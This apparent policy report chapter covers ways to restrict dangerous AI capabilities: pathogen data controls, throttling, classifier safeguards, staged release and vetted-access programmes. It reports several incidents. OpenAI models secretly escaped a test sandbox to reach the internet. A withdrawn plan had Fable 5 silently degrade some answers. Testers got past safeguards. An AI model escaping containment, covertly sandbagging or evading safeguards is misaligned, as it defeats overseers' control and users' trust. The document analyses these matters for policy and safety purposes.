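Many scientists object that these controls would hinder the people who protect the public from disease. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's position that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics, and notes that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data would prevent much harm. The controls would also put developers at a competitive disadvantage. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) warns that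 the main way to exclude hazardous knowledge is to leave out large swaths of data, while the most competitive models use everything available.

Supporters reply that vetted researchers would keep their access. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would protect only a narrow band of data and leave most data open. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by NTI, a group that works to reduce biological and nuclear threats, recommends similar graded access to the tools themselves.

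Vetting can still be slow and unfair. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that committees of the US National Institutes of Health sometimes take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and that researchers can rarely appeal. They propose an independent board with clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants, and public money would pay for secure computing that small laboratories couldn't afford. Other countries with major biology laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could publish the data there.

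*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that outbreaks are the hardest case. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to recognise the outbreak first. In January 2020, vaccine developers began work within days of the virus's genome being published, almost three weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. The exemption would have to apply automatically as soon as doctors report an unexplained cluster of cases, or the controls could delay the response when speed matters most.

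Software defenders have a similar complaint. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect old programs that rarely get a security review. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws will probably be worse at finding them too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs its own model could reduce this conflict by training the model on filtered data, keeping the hazardous knowledge in a separate database, and connecting the two only for trusted users. The model's ability to use information in its prompt is a weakness when anyone can supply that information, but it would be useful in this arrangement. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because it doesn't control what users connect to their own copies.

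## Throttling what a released model can do

Capability throttling means deliberately giving customers less than a model's full abilities. A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave a dangerous ability in the weights and limit how much of it each customer can use. Because the limits are separate from the weights, the company can set them differently for each customer and change them quickly.

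The simplest limit is on the number of requests. Ansari reports that Anthropic's customers may send 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier and 4,000 in the highest. Providers use such caps to share out capacity as well as to prevent abuse. They can also limit computing time, by capping how much a model reasons before it answers or how long an agent may work on a task. A limit on tools might let a model write code but not run it, and a limit on topics might make it refuse questions about nerve agents. A gentler option than refusal is to send the risky request to a weaker model, which answers it instead.

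### Stunting and artificial stupidity

Bostrom's "stunting" was an early version of this idea. Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy developed it in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). They proposed limiting a machine's computing power and memory, and handicapping it on certain tasks until it did them no better than a person. A designer might slow its arithmetic to human speed.

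They wanted to protect people from the machine itself, so their limits would apply no matter who was using it. Today's throttling mostly protects people from other users, which is why vetted customers can get Mythos instead of Fable. It does little about a model that acts against its developer's intentions, especially inside the company, where staff can run the model without the public safeguards.

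Anthropic came closer to artificial stupidity with a safeguard it announced for Fable 5 in June 2026. If a request seemed aimed at developing a frontier language model, Fable 5 was to give a worse answer without telling the user. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's plan to do this by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal processing or applying a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes an outcry in which researchers objected mainly to the secrecy. Within 48 hours the company replaced the plan with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

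The one real advantage of throttling a model secretly is that people probing a safeguard can't tell when they have triggered it. But researchers measuring the model can't tell either, and users can't report mistakes they don't know about. If a company secretly weakens even a few answers, everyone has some reason to doubt the rest.

### One request to Fable 5.1

Suppose a user gives Fable 5.1 (the September 2026 version) the files of a web server program and asks whether an attacker could break in. The provider first checks whether the account may use this model, whether it has exceeded its volume limit, and whether its owner has been vetted for looser safeguards.

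Anthropic's safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity work in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A larger classifier, which is a separate language model, then examines only the flagged traffic, a small part of the total. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

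Whether the safeguards block a request can depend on the type of file the user supplies. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, because defenders usually have it. The safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies distribute most commercial software, because attackers more often have to work from those. File type is only a rough sign of the user's purpose, so this rule will sometimes block a defender who has only the compiled program.

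If the classifiers find nothing, Fable answers. Otherwise, the result depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Opus 4.8 takes over requests about offensive hacking, while the newer Opus 5 takes over those about biology, chemistry or developing frontier language models. Attempts to extract Fable's reasoning get no answer. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically, but API customers have to set this up themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

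The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question is innocent. They also check the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, mainly to detect new ways of bypassing the safeguards and attacks spread over many requests. It says it won't train models on this data and will log every time an employee looks at it. Business customers must accept this data retention to use the company's strongest models.

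Redirecting requests to a weaker model limits what most users can do. The classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is almost exactly as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. This holds only if the user doesn't get past the classifiers. The limit also rises whenever the company upgrades the weaker model, as it did for biology when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8.

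### Ten harmful requests in a million

Harmful requests are rare, so most of a classifier's flags are false alarms, as they are in the monitoring of cloud customers. Suppose that ten in a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will catch about ten harmful requests and flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in a hundred will be correct.

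The developer can change these numbers by moving the cut-off, the score above which the classifier flags a request. The table shows three cut-offs for an imaginary classifier.

| Cut-off | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9 | 100 |
| Middle: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Strict: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.99 | 10,000 |

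Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one adds 1,000 false flags for each additional harmful request caught. Moving from the middle to the strict one adds 100,000. If each false flag does a dollar's worth of damage to someone's work, the strict setting costs $100,000 per additional catch. That would be worth paying to stop a request that could lead to a pandemic, but not one that could lead to a single fraudulent email, so a developer should set a different cut-off for each subject.

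A user who gets a slightly worse answer loses much less than one who gets none, so a developer that redirects requests to a weaker model, rather than refusing them, can use a stricter cut-off. But if the weaker model's answer is useless for the task, redirection is as bad for the user as a refusal.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 without its classifiers illustrate the trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and refusing harmless ones. With no special instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the safety instructions Anthropic adds in its chatbot, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests but refused 0.34% of harmless ones. The harmless test requests all concerned sensitive subjects, so the refusal rate should be lower in ordinary use.

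The base rate also limits what human reviewers can do. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, checking the roughly 1,010 flags at the middle setting takes 84 hours and finds ten harmful requests. A second, more careful classifier can reduce the number of flags. If it keeps 99% of the harmful requests and clears 95% of the innocent ones, about ten harmful and 50 innocent requests remain, so one flag in six is correct. In practice the improvement may be smaller, because different classifiers often flag the same innocent questions.

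Reviewers can also look for accounts with repeated flags. If false flags occurred at random on 0.1% of requests, an innocent customer who sent 100 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of three or more. False flags aren't random, however. A virologist may trigger the classifier every day and look much more suspicious than a novice who asks one dangerous question.

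The 99% is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has even odds of succeeding at least once in about 70 attempts. A provider can suspend the account long before that, or make the attempts expensive. Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a request blocked before the answer begins, but it charges for some refused requests in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It limits these charges to biology, distillation and frontier language model development, where it says false positives are rarest, but some innocent users will still pay for an answer they didn't get.

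### Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic reported at launch that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes both justified and mistaken blocks. If the rate was 5% and one session in 10,000 had a harmful purpose, at least 499 of every 500 triggers affected people who meant no harm. Anthropic wouldn't count all of these as errors, because it intends to block some dual-use work regardless of who is doing it, but a biologist who means no harm can still lose access to the model.

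Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks requests it knows are probably harmless. It calls these requests its "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin gives some protection when a safeguard fails, because a user who gets slightly past the cut-off should reach only low-risk material.

Anthropic says researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. The company still trained a new classifier, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless programming more often. The 99% figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about, so it is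 weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new one.

An average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 93.18% to 55.56%. If blocked questions counted as wrong answers, the safeguards must have blocked about 40% of the test.

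The same article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. The safeguards also make the model harder for outsiders to measure, because scores with them on mix the results of two models, and the public can't use the model with them off.

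A developer can reduce false positives without moving the cut-off. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Fable could then help people interpret laboratory results or study for an exam, but the safeguards still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. The improvement came two months after launch. Anthropic argues that waiting for it would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months, which seems a fair defence of starting with a filter that was too broad.

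The safeguards have held up fairly well in tests by outsiders. Anthropic reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in an external reward programme produced no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. In four sessions, its testers produced a working exploit for a publicly known flaw, each time with help from a second, weaker model. However, a criminal group or an intelligence service could spend far more than 74 hours.

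### Volume limits depend on identity checks

A cap on volume works against harm that takes many requests. The clearest example is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the released model's answers. If the rival needs ten million answers and each account may request 10,000 a day, collecting them would take almost three years with one account but only a day with 1,000 accounts.

The strength of the cap therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. If the provider asks only for an email address, the rival can easily open 1,000 accounts. If it checks a government document and a payment card for each account, the rival has to recruit or impersonate 1,000 people. Even then, a verified customer can pass on requests from others.

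Ansari finds that the main providers all link requests to accounts, but distinguishes this from a full know-your-customer check. The provider knows which account sent a request but may not know who controls it. Anthropic collects identity documents only in certain circumstances, and when a government order in June required it to check nationality in real time, it had no reliable way to do so.

Volume caps can't prevent harm that takes only one answer. Someone who needs a single missing step in making a pathogen will never reach the cap, so only restricting which topics the model will discuss can help.

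### Computing time as a limit on ability

A model can often do more with more time, partly because it can try again. Suppose an agent breaks into a test system in 5% of its attempts and can see immediately whether an attempt has worked. Its chance of success is 5% with one attempt, 64% with 20, and over 99% with 100. A provider can therefore make the agent much less effective at hacking, without changing the model's weights, by allowing one attempt instead of 100.

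A time budget probably restricts an agent most when the agent can easily check its own success, as it can in much of hacking and mathematics. An agent that designs 100 proteins still needs a laboratory to find out which ones work, so a time budget is likely to restrict hacking more than biology.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards off, show a small effect of this kind. The model had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and Anthropic scored 16 steps along the way. It completed an average of 11.80 steps in a single attempt and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early. Both setups had a limit of 300 turns, so the gain came from using more of the allowed turns.

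A more dramatic example came in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that the models used a "substantial amount of inference compute" to reach the internet. A tight compute limit might have stopped them first, but it would also have made the test less informative, because OpenAI wanted to know how capable the models were.

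The main drawback of a time budget on a public model is that it also stops the most valuable legitimate work. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had converted a 50-million-line program in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. A budget tight enough to stop a long hacking campaign would also stop a job like that, unless the provider could tell the two apart in some other way.

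Users can also split a long job into short sessions and have the model save notes in between. Recent models do this well, so the provider would have to count computing time per customer, and the limit would again depend on the identity check. A fixed budget becomes looser as new models get more done in the same time.

### Which limits are feasible

Ansari studied 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 of them rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses in its products. These include volume caps, output filters, agent permissions and tool sandboxes. Providers also already count the tokens that models use for reasoning, so they could enforce a time budget without a new way to measure usage.

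Ansari then rated each method against 12 kinds of adversary: developers, serving companies, users and fine-tuners, each at three levels of resources. Some methods don't apply to some adversaries.

| Limit | Adequate | Partly adequate | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume caps | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Output filters and blocked topics | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Permissions for agents' actions | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
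| Tool authorisation and sandboxes | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The methods work best against ordinary users with few resources, the people they were designed for. Thirteen of the 20 methods are adequate against such users, but only six are adequate against users with moderate resources and three against a state. None is adequate against a state that serves the model itself, because whoever runs the servers can switch off the limits and report that they are still on. Fine-tuning removes safeguards built into the model but not those that run separately on the provider's machines.

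These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second person checked how ready seven of the methods were and agreed exactly on five. The overall pattern is still plausible, and it means a law requiring throttling would mainly restrict the customers of companies that obey it.

### When safeguards block the defenders

In July 2026, safeguards on other companies' models hindered Hugging Face's security staff as they responded to the intrusion by OpenAI's models. The staff wanted to use AI to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried commercial models, but these blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual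 days.

Running their own model also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company, so an open-weight model might have been the better choice even without the blocks. But the responders had lost time during an emergency because of a safeguard that did nothing to stop the attacker. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* quotes Randolph Barr, a security chief at another company, who pointed out that the people investigating the attacking agent faced usage restrictions that the agent did not.

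Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to have it ready before an attack. This is good advice for a company with its own AI hardware but less practical for a small hospital. The advice also depends on someone continuing to publish capable open-weight models, which attackers can use too.

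The usual reply is that providers should keep strict limits for the public and give vetted defenders fuller access. This is a strong argument, because an attack command reads the same whether an attacker or an investigator sends it. A better classifier can recognise some defensive work from its context, and Fable 5.1's safeguards block less incident response than Fable 5's did. But when the text leaves the purpose unclear, the provider needs to know who sent it.

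OpenAI and Anthropic already had programmes for vetted defenders in July, but Diana Kelley, another security chief quoted by SecureWorld, said that no leading provider had a verified route for incident responders. Kahn and Forlini report that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol after the attack. The attack took place over a weekend, and vetting helps in an emergency only if the provider has approved defenders in advance or can check them within minutes.

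## Staged release and trusted access

Trusted access programmes vet users in advance and give those approved access to capabilities that the public doesn't get. They are usually one step in a staged release, in which a developer releases a model to successively larger groups and reviews the findings from each stage before starting the next.

### What to find out before each step

A cautious developer could admit six groups in turn.

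| Next group | What the developer should know first | How it can reverse the step |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Whether the model might damage the company's systems or research, and whether thieves could copy the weights | Shut the model down |
| Outside testers | Whether the testers can keep the model and their findings secure | End their access |
| Vetted partners | What the model can do without safeguards, and who the partners are | Close their accounts |
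| Paying customers | How well the safeguards withstand people who are trying to get past them | Withdraw or throttle the model |
| The whole public | How often the safeguards fail or block harmless work, and whether staff can handle the alerts | Withdraw or throttle the model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | What the model can do after someone removes its safeguards and fine-tunes it for harm | None |

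METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model only before public release is inadequate, because a thief could steal the weights, or the model itself could do harm, while only its developer is using it. This stage, the top row, is easy to forget because most products mainly endanger their buyers. A carmaker, for example, can do its crash tests at any time before the first sale.

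Each stage provides evidence mainly about its participants. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to misuse a model. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to a million users will include about ten. A trial with vetted partners provides even less evidence about attackers, because the developer chose the partners for being trustworthy. If the trial passes without incident, it can show that the model is useful and rarely goes wrong by accident, but the developer still has to hire people to attack the safeguards.

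A developer can reverse any of the first five steps, although it can't undo harm users have already done. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall them, so publishing a dangerous model is a far worse mistake than waiting six months too long.

The step can also happen by accident. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. A release schedule does little good if the developer can't keep the weights secure until the end of it.

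### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release in 2019, with its language model GPT-2. In February, it announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, and publish only a small version with 124 million. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts, or to impersonate others. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers considered the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt.

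OpenAI released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It wanted to give people time to examine each model, discuss its effects on society and see what happened before the next one came out. It knew other groups could build something similar, but hoped fewer would do so at first. It also gave four research organisations early access to the larger versions so they could study propaganda, bias and ways to detect machine-written text.

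By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a model as large as the full version. Some developers, including Hugging Face, had adopted staged release. Others published larger models before November, and OpenAI then continued its own staged release mainly to provide a complete example of the process.

In its final report, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. One research partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too inaccurate to use alone. The lack of visible misuse was fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI could not see what people did with their own copies and had only just released the most capable version.

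Staged release can mislead a developer that compares each model only with the previous one, because a series of increases that each seem minor can add up to a dangerous level of capability. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small last increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model, but the 774-million-parameter version it had already released had added 0.65 points. Developers should also compare each new model with what was available before the first release.

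### Lending out a tool

Withholding the larger versions of GPT-2 was a poor way to limit misuse. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that the smaller versions were also worse at harmless tasks, and that people who downloaded one could alter it as they liked. Withholding part of the software doesn't solve the problem, because users will know either too little to run it or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive answers. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users couldn't run it until they found substitute code online, after which they could use it without restriction.

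Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without giving them a copy. The developer needs use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what. It also needs controls on modification and reproduction, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove the use controls. Laboratories that make DNA to order work similarly. They screen each order and don't give customers the synthesis machine. OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was an early example in AI. The company kept it on its own servers, allowed some uses, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case.

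Solaiman arranged the release options along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's website, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data. More open models are easier for outsiders to study. Staged release fits a little awkwardly in this list because it describes movement along the gradient rather than a fixed level of access. Solaiman also warns that restricting who may download a model is unreliable, since researchers pass files on to colleagues. The trusted access programmes of 2026 avoid this problem by keeping the weights with the provider.

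### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI began its trusted access programme for security work on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company checks who users are because security requests are ambiguous. The programme is open to security professionals and teams that do defensive work, and more permissive models are available by invitation. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in important software.

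In April, OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes a new model version that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse fewer legitimate security requests. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access.

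Suppose a company has repaired a publicly known flaw in its website and wants to check the repair. At the default access level, GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw, but offers to help find affected software. A vetted user gets working attack code and can run it against a test copy of the site, but the model still declines to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to defenders of critical infrastructure, will also attack live websites. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive and doesn't expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so the vetting is the main barrier between an attacker and the most dangerous behaviour.

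OpenAI says its safeguards still block vetted users from stealing passwords, deploying malware or attacking other people's systems. But a web address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to a security test. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission before it can widen access much further.

An attacker could also take over a vetted user's account. Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive models to turn on stronger login protection, designed to defeat fake login pages. An organisation can instead declare that its staff already log in securely, which is more convenient but gives OpenAI less assurance.

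OpenAI's counterpart for biology is GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model for vetted users. In June, Anthropic announced plans to give a small number of life scientists access to Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The safeguards against hacking would stay on, in line with the principle of least privilege, since life scientists rarely need hacking capabilities for their work.

Anthropic gave an example of what these scientists could gain. Its researchers asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The model outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The same ability could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

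### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, giving the model to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. The partners were to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

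Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

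It did give one for open-source software, which anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results for serious flaws:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| The model flagged a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| Security experts assessed it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
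| The maintainers patched it | 75 |

Anthropic sent maintainers 175 of the 530 reports without an expert assessment, because the maintainers had asked for them directly. If the flaws that experts hadn't yet assessed were real and serious at the same rate as the ones they had, the model had found nearly 3,900 such flaws, and maintainers had repaired about 2% of them.

This is partly because the programme was only six weeks old, and some maintainers may have made repairs without announcing them. But maintainers also had more reports than they could handle. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

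Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

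Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, to the public on 9 June, two months after Glasswing began. It had written on 22 May that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a release, and on 2 June that it had yet to develop them. At the launch a week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough. It may simply have been waiting for its last tests. Fable 5's wide safety margin also made the problem easier, because a broad filter doesn't have to be precise.

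Anthropic also had a commercial reason to hurry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the launch came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to sell shares. The timing doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate, and they later held up fairly well in outside tests. But when a company has the most to gain from a release, its judgment alone is a poor basis for deciding whether the release is ready.

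By the usual convention, a software maintainer has 90 days to repair a flaw before the finder publishes it. For a flaw reported on the day Glasswing began, that period ended on 6 July, four weeks after Fable 5 came out. Because the repairs were far from finished, the public release depended on the safeguards.

### Finding a flaw is only the beginning

Early access prevents an attack only if defenders finish several steps before attackers have equally good tools. Someone has to find the flaw and confirm it is real, the maintainer has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Suppose finding and confirming a flaw takes a month, patching it takes two weeks, and a hospital installs the update three months later. The hospital is safe from that flaw after four and a half months. If attackers get comparable tools after six months, it has six weeks to spare. If they get them after four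 months, it is exposed for two weeks. If it never installs the patch, early access doesn't protect it.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so the hospital in this example would probably be in time. But a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. A user who installs updates late may be in more danger than before the patch was released.

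It therefore matters which part of an attack Mythos Preview improved. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. It combines about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

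The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 major organisations rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is a small test because its maintainers had already checked it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

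Epoch AI's findings support withholding Mythos Preview from the public more strongly than they support giving it to defenders early. The model's clearest advance was in exploitation, which attackers need, whereas defenders could already find many flaws with models that anyone could buy. Exploitation also helps defenders, because a working attack proves that a flaw is real. Defenders then waste less time on false alarms and can better decide which flaws to repair first.

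Since repairs are now the slowest part, defenders may gain as much from help with patching as from a better model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a patching tool, companies used it with Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Many of those flaws were presumably less serious than the ones Mythos Preview found in open-source software. Anthropic thinks the work went quickly mainly because the companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

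### Who has to wait

The early partners got a tool that their competitors couldn't buy. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, described Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so access to Mythos Preview could help them win customers from smaller rivals. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even after the June expansion, its roughly 200 partners were at most about 0.1% of that number.

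The best defence of this choice is that one repair by a large supplier protects everyone who uses its software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Kenya can install the patch without access to Mythos. That justifies starting with the makers of widely used software. Such repairs don't help if the flaw is in an appointment system that a local programmer wrote for the clinic, and the argument is no reason to prefer one security company to another.

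Shevlane answers the broader complaint that restricted access concentrates power. He argues that publishing a model lets users do what they like with it but gives them no say over what others do. The weak also don't necessarily gain most when a tool becomes widely available. Anyone can buy handcuffs, for instance, but they are mainly useful to the police, who have the legal power to make arrests. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, so that the developer doesn't have to.

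Glasswing took only a small step in this direction. Anthropic consulted the US government, which soon began to delay some releases, but the company still chose the partners. Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear rules, deadlines and a right of appeal for pathogen data. The same measures would make a programme like Glasswing fairer without giving the model to unvetted users.

### Less than a week to test a model

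Restricted access also makes a developer's statements harder to check. Most independent researchers had to rely on what Anthropic and a few selected testers told them about Claude Mythos Preview. A sceptic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, complained that Anthropic was announcing a powerful model that nobody else could evaluate. This was an exaggeration, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model and reported a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

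Even selected testers often work under tight time limits. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the testing group Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can usually find obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

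Deeper access to a model helps testers find dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the results. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model and see some of its internal signals, such as the probability it gives each possible next token. White-box access lets them examine and change everything inside the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large improvements, and white-box access for models that are a step change or whose release depends on the test results.

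Companies have reasons to hesitate. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, employees have to supervise them, and a month of testing can delay a launch. The developer may also change the model during testing, so the testers examine a different version from the one released to the public. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use for auditors, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised work on site.

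Developers have the least reason to worry about leaks from testers when they plan to publish a model's weights. Everyone will soon have white-box access, so denying it to testers in the last few weeks before release protects little. Deep, long testing also makes the most sense for these models, because developers can't withdraw them after release.

### Too dangerous to sell but not to use

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, 42 days before its announcement and 105 days before the public got a model of the same class. According to Anthropic's risk report, they used it heavily for programming, generating data and other work by agents. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and wrote that it would have to speed up its safety work to keep the risk low.

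A company that won't sell a model for fear of misuse can still reasonably use it internally, because it knows its employees and can monitor them, and few are likely to want to use the model for something like an attack on a power grid. But internal use may be the riskiest stage if the danger comes from the model itself, because the model helps write the company's code and may help build its own successor.

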